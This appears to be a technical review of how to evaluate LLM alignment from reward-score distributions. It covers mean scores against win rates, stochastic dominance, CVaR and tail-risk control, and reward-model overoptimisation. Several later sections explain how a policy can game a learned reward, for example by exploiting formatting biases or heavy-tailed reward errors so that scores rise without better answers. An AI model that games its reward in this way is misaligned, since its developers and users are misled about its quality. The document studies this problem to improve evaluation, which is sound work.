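*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compares four versions of OPT-350M, a very small model from Meta: the base model, an SFT version, a DPO version and one trained with SFT and then DPO. Each version answered 50 ordinary prompts and 50 prompts that contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape", with at most 50 tokens per answer. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers, and Pant drew box plots of the uncentred scores.

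The base model had the widest spread and the lowest medians. The two versions with SFT had higher scores that were closer together. Pant takes the narrower spread of SFT+DPO as a sign of "more reliable and stable alignment performance" across prompts.

The plot can't support that. Pant switched off random sampling and scored one answer per prompt, so the plot doesn't show how much the answers to one prompt vary. The boxes show variation between prompts, which includes each prompt's arbitrary constant. All four versions answered the same prompts, so the constants alone can't explain why one box is narrower than another. They can still exaggerate the difference, for example if a version gained most on prompts with low constants. A model that answered every prompt badly could also have a very narrow box.

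The other results are also less favourable to SFT+DPO than the abstract's claim that it beat the other versions on every metric. Pant called an answer harmless if it scored at least −3, and helpful if it scored above −2.

| Version | Harmless answers | Mean score, harmful prompts | Helpful answers | Mean score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | −1.32 |
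| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | −2.35 |
| SFT+DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | −1.15 |

SFT+DPO was the most helpful version, but it gave fewer harmless answers than SFT and had the lowest mean score on the harmful prompts. With 50 answers, the standard error of each harmlessness rate is about seven percentage points, so none of the differences between those rates is convincing. The gains in helpfulness over the base model are much larger and probably real.

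The threshold also works only if −3 means the same thing on every prompt. Pant notes that the base model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant replies and that these tend to score very low. An empty reply to a question about how to kill someone could therefore count as harmful. Some of the base model's long lower tail may consist of useless answers rather than dangerous ones.

### Mean scores beside win rates

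In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one large reward model, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as a stand-in for the true judge. They used it to label the training pairs, and they computed both the mean score and the win rate against the SFT model from its scores. Any disagreement between the two measures must therefore come from the score distributions.

Three rounds of DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's mean score on the validation prompts from 5.245 to 5.725, and the model won 85.4% of comparisons. The researchers used those prompts to choose between checkpoints, so the separate test prompts are a fairer measure. The mean score on the test prompts rose from 5.284 to 5.746, and the win rate was 83.0%.

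A gain of 0.46 on a score of about 5 looks small beside a win rate of 83%, but the scale has no fixed zero. What matters is how the gain compares with the spread of the per-prompt gaps. If those gaps are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, then

hard win rate = Φ(m / s)

An average gap of 0.46 and a win rate of 83% imply a standard deviation of about 0.48. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other policies from Sun and colleagues.

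| Policy and prompts | Gain in mean over SFT | Win rate over SFT | Implied spread of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, DPO, first round (test) | 0.228 | 68.0% | 0.49 |
| 8B, DPO, third round (test) | 0.462 | 83.0% | 0.48 |
| 70B, DPO (AlpacaEval) | 0.255 | 82.2% | 0.28 |
| 70B, RLOO (AlpacaEval) | 0.253 | 76.1% | 0.36 |
| 70B, offline training, third round (test) | 0.512 | 90.3% | 0.39 |
| 70B, online training, third round (test) | 0.587 | 90.1% | 0.46 |

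Between the first and third rounds, the 8B model's gain doubled while the implied spread hardly changed. This is consistent with the whole distribution of gaps moving up, although other shapes could give the same two numbers.

The third and fourth rows have almost the same mean gain, but DPO's win rate is six percentage points higher than that of RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method. The mean gap can be split into wins and losses (ignoring ties):

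mean gap = p · W − (1 − p) · L

where p is the win rate, W the average size of a win and L the average size of a loss. RLOO won less often and gained as much, so its wins must have been larger on average or its losses smaller. Those two cases would matter very differently to a deployer, and the published averages can't tell them apart. With 805 prompts, the difference in win rates is about three standard errors even without pairing, but each 70B policy comes from a single training run.

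In the last two rows, the offline policy learned from responses collected before each round, and the online policy learned from responses generated during training. Their win rates are nearly equal, but the online policy has a higher mean. On the validation prompts, the online policy had the higher mean (6.061 against 5.970) but the lower win rate (91.2% against 92.9%). Both win rates are near saturation.

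A disagreement between mean score and win rate is harder to interpret when the two come from different models. The CRPO paper reports mean Skywork scores for four of its languages, and win rates against the SFT model with a GPT-5 model as the judge. Three models, three training methods and four languages give 36 cases. In 32 of them, the two measures agreed on whether the policy was better than the SFT model. In the other four, the policy had a higher mean but a win rate below 50%, and three of those were in Swahili. The largest conflict was in Swahili for Llama-2-7B trained with CRPO. Its mean score rose from −2.90 to −2.18, but it won only 43.7% of comparisons.

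A few large gains may have outweighed many small losses. But the mean scores came from the held-out prompts and the win rates from AlpacaEval, so the policy may have done better on one set than the other. The judge's instructions also led it to penalise answers in the wrong language, and the reward model may have penalised them less. Scoring the AlpacaEval responses with Skywork would remove the difference in prompts, and a plot of the per-prompt gaps would then show whether a few large gains did outweigh many small losses.

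Ahrabian and colleagues avoided this problem by using one reward model for both the mean reward and the direct comparison. The best run of SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, had a mean reward about 0.04 points above that of DPO's best run. In a direct comparison, SimPO scored higher on 51.1% of prompts and DPO on 47.5%. The researchers recommend direct comparisons because a few outliers with very high rewards can distort an average. This is sound advice when the outliers don't deserve their scores, but a direct comparison also hides how far a truly bad response scores below the other model's response.

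### What a change in shape can support

If every quantile of the centred scores rises by the same amount, the reward model rates the new policy higher across the whole range, though scores on some prompts may still have fallen. A shortcut can also produce an even shift. If the reward model gave every list an extra half point, a policy that turned all of its answers into lists would gain half a point at every quantile.

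A deployer who worries about bad answers benefits most from a shorter lower tail, but also needs to know which answers have disappeared from it. If the base model in Pant's study had only replaced its empty replies with fluent text, its lowest scores would probably have risen without any dangerous answer becoming safer. Reading the lowest-scoring responses from both policies would show whether this had happened.

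An increase in very high scores is the weakest evidence of improvement when the scores come from the reward model used in training. Developers do want more high scores when the reward reliably measures success, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training on the whole reward distribution, partly because policies with the same mean can have very different chances of a high reward. A learned preference score needs an independent check before more high scores can be taken as improvement. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises engineers to track score distributions and look for responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent tests.

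A narrower spread is good only if the scores are also high enough. Even then, responses to one prompt may have similar scores either because they are all good in different ways or because the policy has started to repeat itself. Wang and colleagues saw their raw-reward harmlessness policy give similar answers even to different questions. An evaluator who wants to call a policy consistent should therefore sample several responses to each prompt, check that their typical score has not fallen, and measure how much the texts differ.

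## Stochastic dominance and the risk of bad responses

The ranking of two policies can change when the evaluator switches from the mean score to the median, or from the median to the fifth percentile. Stochastic dominance, which economists use to compare risky investments, avoids the choice of a single statistic by comparing the whole distributions. If one policy dominates another, large classes of users would agree on which is better. Often neither dominates, and the evaluator then has to decide how much weight to give bad responses.

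### First-order dominance

Policy A's scores first-order dominate policy B's if they are at least as high at every quantile:

Q_A(u) ≥ Q_B(u) for every u between 0 and 1

On a quantile-difference plot, the curve never drops below zero. An equivalent condition uses the distribution function F(s), the share of responses that score s or less:

F_A(s) ≤ F_B(s) for every score s

So A fails no more often than B, wherever the evaluator sets the pass mark.

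A person's utility function assigns a value to each score. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) explains that if model A first-order dominates model B, A's average utility is at least as high as B's for everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones. This is because, when both sets of scores are sorted, each of A's scores is at least as high as the B score of the same rank, and so is its utility. Someone who fears disastrous answers and someone who hopes for an occasional brilliant one would therefore both accept A.

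First-order dominance also still holds after any increasing transformation of the scores, because the transformation keeps every pair of quantiles in order. It therefore doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. But the same transformation has to apply to every score. If each prompt's scores include a different arbitrary constant, the constants can create or destroy dominance in the pooled scores.

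On any one prompt, best-of-N and the exponential tilt both first-order dominate the reference policy, because they reweight its responses by a factor that never falls as the score rises. Neither dominates the other. In the earlier example, the distribution functions of best-of-4 and the tilt cross near the 28th percentile. Best-of-4 has the higher scores at percentiles below that point, and the tilt has the higher scores above it.

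### Dominance and win rate

If A first-order dominates B on a prompt and the two responses are independent draws, A's hard win rate against B is at least 50%, counting ties as half. B's win rate against an independent copy of itself is exactly 50%. Replacing the copy's scores with A's, rank by rank, lowers none of them, so the copy's win rate can't fall. If A dominates on every prompt, its win rate over the whole benchmark is also at least 50%.

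A high win rate does not imply stochastic dominance. A policy that scores +0.1 on 90% of prompts and −5 on the rest wins 90% of comparisons with a baseline that always scores 0, but its fifth percentile is −5, while the baseline's is 0.

Even the first implication fails with pooled scores. Suppose a baseline scores 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, and policy A scores 3.1, 1.1 and 2.1 on the same prompts. In ascending order, A's scores are 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, so A dominates the baseline when scores are pooled. Yet A wins only the first prompt and loses the other two. If we subtract the baseline's score on each prompt, A has 2.1, −0.9 and −0.9 and the baseline has three zeros, so A no longer dominates.

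### Second-order dominance

Policies C and D in the table below each have ten equally likely scores on the same prompt. The last two columns show the average of the scores up to that rank.

| Rank, from the worst | Score of C | Score of D | Average so far, C | Average so far, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0 | −1.5 | −6.00 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −2.75 | −1.35 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.57 | −0.83 |
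| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.93 | −0.53 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.52 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Policies C and D have equal mean scores, but neither first-order dominates the other. C scores higher at nine of the ten ranks and wins 63% of independent comparisons, but its worst response scores far below D's.

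D does dominate C in the second order. The definition compares the areas under the two distribution functions:

∫ F_D(s) ds ≤ ∫ F_C(s) ds, with both integrals running from −∞ to t, for every t

Each integral equals the average shortfall below t, E[max(t − s, 0)], with responses that score above t counted as zero. Second-order dominance means that D has at least as high an average utility for every chooser with an increasing, concave utility function. For such a chooser, an extra point adds no more utility to a good response than to a bad one. This is the usual definition of risk aversion, and it includes the borderline case of a chooser who cares only about the mean. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, which implies that D's mean is at least as high.

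Unlike first-order dominance, second-order dominance depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If we change C's worst score from −6 to −2, all 20 scores stay in the same order, but C's mean rises to 1.0 and D no longer dominates. Favouring D on this basis therefore requires evidence that the −6 response is that much worse than the others, and ordinary preference data give only weak evidence of this.

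*Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) illustrates second-order dominance with two normal distributions that have the same mean, where the narrower one dominates. But penalising spread by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean can contradict dominance, as Nitsure and colleagues point out. For example, a policy that scores 0 nine times in ten and 10 the other time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives −2, which ranks this policy below one that always scores 0, even though it never scores below 0 itself.

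### Failure rates and the worst share of responses

A deployer often wants one number for the lower tail. One option is the failure rate, the share of responses that score below a threshold c. With c = −1, the failure rate is 10% for C and 20% for D. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean score of the worst share α of responses. At α = 20%, CVaR is −2.75 for C and −1.35 for D (second row of the table), because C's failures, though less frequent, score much lower than D's.

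The failure rate is the better measure if all failures, such as revealing a password, do about the same harm. It needs only a threshold, and an increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged if the threshold is transformed too. CVaR is better when severity varies, but only if the reward scale measures severity. CVaR can also be more informative than a quantile. For example, C's second-worst score out of ten is 0.5, which doesn't reflect the −6 below it.

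Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α = max over t of { t − (1/α) · E[max(t − s, 0)] }

For C at α = 20%, the maximum is at t = 0.5. The average shortfall below 0.5 is 0.65, which gives 0.5 − 5 × 0.65 = −2.75, as before. By the formula, if one policy's average shortfall is no greater than another's at every t, its CVaR is at least as high at every α. The reverse is also true, so checking second-order dominance is equivalent to comparing CVaR at every level, and the last two columns of the table are enough to do this.

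An evaluator with many prompts can calculate CVaR in two ways. Liu and colleagues calculate it separately for each prompt and then average the results. Each prompt's arbitrary constant shifts both policies' CVaR by the same amount, so it cancels in the comparison. This method measures how badly a policy can answer a typical prompt, but a large gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another. It also needs at least 20 responses per prompt for the worst 5% to include one full response. The other method pools the scores from all prompts and calculates CVaR once. This also finds the worst prompts, but it requires scores that are comparable across prompts.

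*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) calculates a pooled CVaR for 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language-model judges rate each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and *SHARP* combines their ratings into one risk score. Higher scores mean greater risk, so the relevant tail is the top 5% of prompts, about 45. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same mean risk, 0.46 and 0.45, but in the worst 5% they averaged 3.50 and 3.78.

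Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages conceal worst-case behaviour, but their table gives only modest support for this. Ranking the 11 models by CVaR instead of the mean only swaps those two models. The mean also separates the models more in relative terms, with the highest almost 14 times the lowest, compared with five times for CVaR. Confidence intervals for CVaR overlap for some neighbouring models. When models differ this much in overall quality, the mean may be a good guide to the tail. The tail matters more when the means are close, as they often are for two versions of the same policy.

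Liu and colleagues argue that no single α suits every use, since a medical adviser needs more caution than a creative-writing tool. They therefore train one policy that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution without retraining. They report that it performs about as well as separate policies trained for each level.

### When neither policy dominates

The main objection to dominance is that it often can't rank two distributions. Cen and colleagues call it a partial order, meaning that some pairs have no ranking. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations never have a first-order ranking, however far apart their means are. If one has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first has the higher score at every quantile above about 10⁻²³. No one would ever see a response that rare, but the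 reversal below that quantile is enough to rule out both first-order and second-order dominance.

"Almost" dominance ignores small violations. Nitsure and colleagues measure them with a violation ratio. For the claim that A first-order dominates B, the ratio is

ε = ∫ max(Q_B(u) − Q_A(u), 0)² du / ∫ (Q_B(u) − Q_A(u))² du

The numerator includes only the quantiles where A is behind. The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A, and the ratios for the two opposite claims add up to 1. The second-order version replaces each quantile with the area under the quantile function up to that point. The evaluator accepts a claim of almost dominance if the ratio is below a chosen limit. Nitsure and colleagues tried limits of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4.

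Squaring gives large gaps more weight. In the table, D is behind C at nine of the ten ranks, but the violation ratio for the claim that D first-order dominates C is only 0.17, because D's 4.5-point lead at the worst rank outweighs the rest. If we relabel C's worst score of −6 as −2, the ratio rises to 0.94, and C almost dominates D instead. Almost dominance therefore loses the main advantage of first-order dominance, which is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

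To rank many models without setting a limit on the violation ratio, Nitsure and colleagues average each model's violation ratios against all the others and put the lowest average first. They also test whether the differences could be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that one model does not dominate the other, and they use 1,000 bootstrap resamples to estimate the uncertainty in the violation ratios. They divide the 5% significance level by 66, the number of pairs among 12 models. They then combine the pairwise results into one ranking with a Borda count, which gives a model points according to how many others it beats.

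They applied this to 12 models on about 5,000 instructions, with eight automatic metrics that compared each response with an expected answer. They converted each score to its quantile among all models' results and took the geometric mean of the eight quantiles, which heavily penalises a response that does very badly on even one metric. The models' quantile curves crossed too often to give a clear ranking, but their CVaR curves were easier to separate. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate, but its long lower tail put it close to last by both orders of dominance.

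As a check, they compared the rankings with one based on ChatGPT's evaluations of the same responses. Second-order dominance on the combined metrics agreed with it fairly well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.70 to 0.75, and the win-rate ranking agreed much less. However, the ChatGPT ranking also used second-order dominance, which gave that method an advantage. Flan-T5 is better evidence that counting wins can hide a model's worst responses.

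A second experiment measured toxicity in five models, with ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts. First- and second-order dominance gave the same overall ranking, with MPT-30B as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most. The ranking depended more on which text was scored than on the order of dominance. Falcon 40B ranked fourth when only the completion was scored, and second when the prompt was included.

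Cen and colleagues propose another way to compare two policies when neither dominates the other. They measure the largest difference, over a chosen range of scores, between the two distribution functions or, for second-order dominance, between their integrals. A training method can then search for a policy that no alternative dominates by more than a small margin. Several very different policies may meet that condition, so it excludes bad choices without identifying a best one.

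A comparison can still be useful when neither distribution dominates. Best-of-4 has the higher CVaR for every α up to about two thirds, but the tilt has the higher mean. A hospital and a brainstorming tool could reasonably choose differently, and a single ranking would hide the reason. But a crossing that depends on one or two sampled responses may be only noise, so an evaluator should check for dominance only over the quantiles that her sample can estimate.

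### Training with dominance

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, turn first-order dominance into a training method called AOT. It uses the same log-probability ratios between the new and reference policies as DPO. Instead of comparing the two responses in each pair, the unpaired version of AOT sorts the ratios for all the preferred responses in a batch, sorts those for all the rejected responses, and compares the two lists rank by rank. The loss is

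(1/n) · Σ h(uᵢ − vᵢ)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th lowest preferred and rejected values, and h is a penalty that falls as the gap grows. Melnyk and colleagues got the best results with the same logistic penalty that DPO uses.

Sorting removes the need for pairs, so AOT can learn from data in which each prompt has only one response, labelled good or bad. But as with other pooled scores, the prompt term in the DPO reward no longer cancels, and the preferred responses' scores could dominate the rejected responses' scores even if the preferred responses score lower in most pairs. A paired version of AOT cancels the prompt term by subtracting the log-probability of the rejected response from that of the preferred one on each prompt. It then trains the new policy so that the distribution of these differences dominates the reference policy's.

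The researchers trained Merlinite-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on more than 60,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 then compared its responses with reference responses on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 17.1% |
| KTO | 24.9% |
| DPO | 27.4% |
| IPO | 27.7% |
| AOT, paired | 29.9% |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3% |

KTO and IPO are other methods that train directly on preference data. Unpaired AOT's lead over DPO is promising, but each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, AOT and DPO scored within about a point of each other. The main evidence for AOT is a win rate, which can't show whether the policy gives fewer bad responses. The stochastic dominance in AOT's loss applies to responses from the training data, not to the reward scores of text the policy generates.

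Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply dominance to the policy's own responses. They build on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while it keeps the average cost below a limit, so many very safe responses can make up for a few harmful ones. The new method, RAD, instead requires

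∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where the quantiles are those of the costs, κ is the required improvement, and w(q) sets how much each quantile matters. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, and CVaR weights consider only the highest costs.

This constraint doesn't guarantee dominance, because it adds up the improvements at quantiles where the new policy is better and ignores the quantiles where it is worse. Suppose κ = 10, and training lowers the cost by 11 points at 95% of quantiles but raises it by 50 in the worst 5%. The policy passes with equal weights, because the left-hand side is 10.45, but it would fail with CVaR weights on the worst 5%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the ignored violations to vanish, and say that these usually approach zero by the end of training.

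In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the cost model rated 55% of the SFT model's responses as safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. RAD reached 97% with CVaR weights but only 92% with equal weights, so its advantage over Safe RLHF seems to come from the emphasis on the tail, not from comparing whole distributions. However, the CVaR version had a higher average cost score than Safe RLHF and won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

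The cost model also supplied the training signal, so HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, is a fairer test. GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons, tied 46.5% and lost 24.9%, for a win rate of about 52% when ties count as half. The best version, with weights that rise smoothly towards the highest costs, reached about 55%. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the CVaR version's share of wins had a standard deviation of nearly eight percentage points. All versions clearly beat the SFT model, but their advantage over Safe RLHF is small and uncertain.

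As a policy's bad responses become rarer, any method that trains on them has less data to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes generating low-reward responses more often during training than the policy would by itself, so that rare failures still affect the weights.

### Calibrating a cutoff to human ratings

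Controlling the tail of machine scores is of little use if the scores don't match human judgments about which responses are harmful. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) choose a cutoff on the machine score without changing the policy. They aim to keep the CVaR of human-rated harm below a target, such as an average rating of 0.25 in the worst 10% of cases.

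1. The policy generates many responses to each prompt in a calibration set. A machine scores each one for harm, and people rate the same responses.
2. For each possible cutoff, the method keeps the responses with machine scores below it and records the worst human rating among them on each prompt.
3. It calculates the CVaR of these worst ratings over all the prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
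4. It picks the highest cutoff at which the result, there and at every lower cutoff, stays within the target.

In use, the policy generates responses until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer if none does. With a margin for 95% confidence, about 95% of calibration sets would produce a cutoff that meets the target. The machine scores don't need a meaningful scale and can even be badly wrong, but a poor scorer makes the cutoff stricter, so the policy has to generate more responses before one passes.

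Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with 40 responses each from Llama 2 7B. They chose the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35. The measured CVaR stayed below every target. Two older methods also met the targets but were more cautious than necessary and needed more responses per prompt. The number of responses needed fell as the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78.

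The "human" ratings in this test came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rather than from people, and the machine scores came from a version of Detoxify retrained on a biased sample. The experiment therefore confirms that the statistics work, but real annotators may differ from a machine in less regular ways. According to the paper's introduction, the guarantees hold for finite samples, but the theorem for the recommended version holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. The two more cautious methods have finite-sample guarantees.

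The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. If users start asking more dangerous questions, the cutoff may no longer meet the target. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses data that change over time and tests its method on responses that gradually become more toxic. It too uses Detoxify in place of human annotators.

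## When higher scores stop meaning better responses

A reward model usually stays fixed while developers optimise a policy against it. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common, and the policy's scores rise without any gain in quality. An evaluator who sees a score density shift to the right therefore has to determine how much of the shift reflects better responses.

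### Why selection favours errors

Write the proxy score of a response as

s = q + e

where q is its true quality and e is the reward model's error. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a method that selects high scores favours both.

Suppose a response's proxy score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected quality of a response with score s is then s/2, so only half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in expected quality. Best-of-4 raises the mean proxy score by 1.46 and the mean quality by 0.73. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. The highest-scoring response is still the best choice because expected quality rises with the score.

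That changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In the last column of the table below, the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common example.

| Proxy score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
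| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The chance that a response has quality above 10 is less than 10⁻²³, while the chance of a heavy-tailed error above 10 is about one in 1,000. A response that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary answer that the reward model badly overrates. With this kind of error, a response that scores 3 is a better choice than one that scores 10.

### When a KL penalty fails

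Developers use the KL penalty to keep a policy away from responses like these. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the proxy score's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high mean proxy score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy, even though their responses are no better on average than the reference policy's.

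A simple construction shows why. Let p be the reference policy's chance of scoring above a very high threshold t. The new policy behaves like the reference policy most of the time, but with a small probability a it gives one of the reference policy's responses that score above t. Its mean score rises by at least roughly a·t, and its divergence from the reference policy is at most a·log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so we can raise t and lower a to keep a·t the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

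For example, suppose p = 1/t³, t = 10,000 and a = 0.001. The mean score rises by about 10 points, the divergence is at most 0.028, and the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If quality has a limited range, average quality hardly changes. With normally distributed scores, log(1/p) grows roughly as t²/2, so the same gain in mean score requires more divergence as t rises.

The theorem assumes that the heavy tail comes from the error, not quality. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, a looser penalty lets the optimal policy reach higher quality. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist near the reference policy. To find one, PPO would have to discover responses that the reference policy almost never gives, and a real reward model can't give unlimited scores to texts of limited length.

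### Proxy and gold reward models

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of responses, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaces the human raters with a model. As Aouad and colleagues describe the design, a fixed "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses. Researchers then train a proxy reward model on those labels, optimise a policy against the proxy, and measure the result with the gold model.

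Gao and his co-authors found that the gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to √K and then fell, where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Later work found a similar rise and fall with methods like DPO that have no separate reward model. Gao's team also varied the amount of preference data, but found no simple law for its effect.

The design gives every response a known "true" score, but the gold model only approximates human judgment. If both reward models share a fault, such as scoring confident language too highly, the policy can raise the gold reward by exploiting it.

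### How far the data can take a policy

Aouad and colleagues take up the question that Gao's team left open: how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Whatever the training method, the gain in mean gold reward over the reference policy is at most

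σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit of σ√(2K) also applies to the exponential tilt. The limit from the data follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of m standard normal draws is at most √(2 log m), which gives the bound up to the small "+1". Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, even when the preference labels are noisy.

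Once the divergence K exceeds roughly log(2pM), the bound stops rising. The policy's proxy reward may still increase as it moves further, but the data can't support a higher gold reward. If pM is 1,000, this happens at a divergence of about 7.6, where the gain is at most 3.9σ. With 100 times as much data, the divergence limit is about 12.2 and the maximum gain is about 4.9σ. Doubling the dataset raises the divergence limit by only about 0.7.

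The theorem doesn't explain why gold reward falls after its peak. It uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, so the mean proxy and gold rewards are always equal. The fall must come from how trained reward models differ from that ideal. Developers also can't measure p directly, so they can't use the formula to calculate a specific KL limit for a real project.

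To test the predicted effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained each proxy on datasets of increasing size, from 600 comparisons up to the full set, and tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest mean gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192, where the divergence is about 8. They repeated the test with a simulated exponential tilt.

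The peak gain was nearly linear in √(log M). With noiseless labels, where the response with the higher gold reward always won, R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) was between 0.970 and 0.992. The paper's headline figure of 97% to 99% comes from these tests. When the researchers sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, about a third of them changed, and R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

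The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because log M reached 0.990 and did slightly better on the noisy labels. The two functions are almost linearly related over the tested range, with an R² of about 0.998, so ten data points can hardly distinguish them. Paired tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

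The design also leaves it unclear what M measures. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may come from the wider range of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The fits describe the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, and a developer would need that divergence to set a KL limit. The researchers did not train policies or collect human preferences, and they name both as future work.

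The law still changes how an evaluator should read a score density. The same two-point gain is more credible at a divergence of 2 than at 20, and more credible when the reward model was trained on a large, varied dataset. A report of a higher mean score should therefore include the divergence and the amount of preference data.

### Where the scores turn

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the point at which best-of-N starts to do harm. (This is a different Gui from the first author of the *BoNBoN* paper.) They use a calibration curve, c(u), which is the average true quality of responses at quantile u of the proxy scores for a prompt. The winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1), so the mean quality under best-of-N is

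∫ c(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1

In best-of-N sampling with N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of proxy scores. A reward model can therefore be accurate on 99% of responses and still lead to poor selections. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, quality under best-of-N also has at most one peak as N grows.

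When quality is bounded and the error is independent, the tail of the error distribution determines how quality changes as N grows without limit. With normal error, quality approaches the best possible value. With Laplace error, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off below that value. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the reference policy's average, because an extreme score no longer carries information about quality. A stronger correlation between score and quality only delays the decline. In one calculation, half of the responses were correct and the error followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The best N was 11 both for a small error and for one three times as large.

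Normally distributed errors can also reduce response quality if they are largest for bad responses. Bad responses then receive most of the extremely high scores, so best-of-N selects the worst responses as N grows. In one simulation with such errors, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality fell once N passed 32.

Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in real reward models. They used an existing dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks whose answers a program can check. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts.

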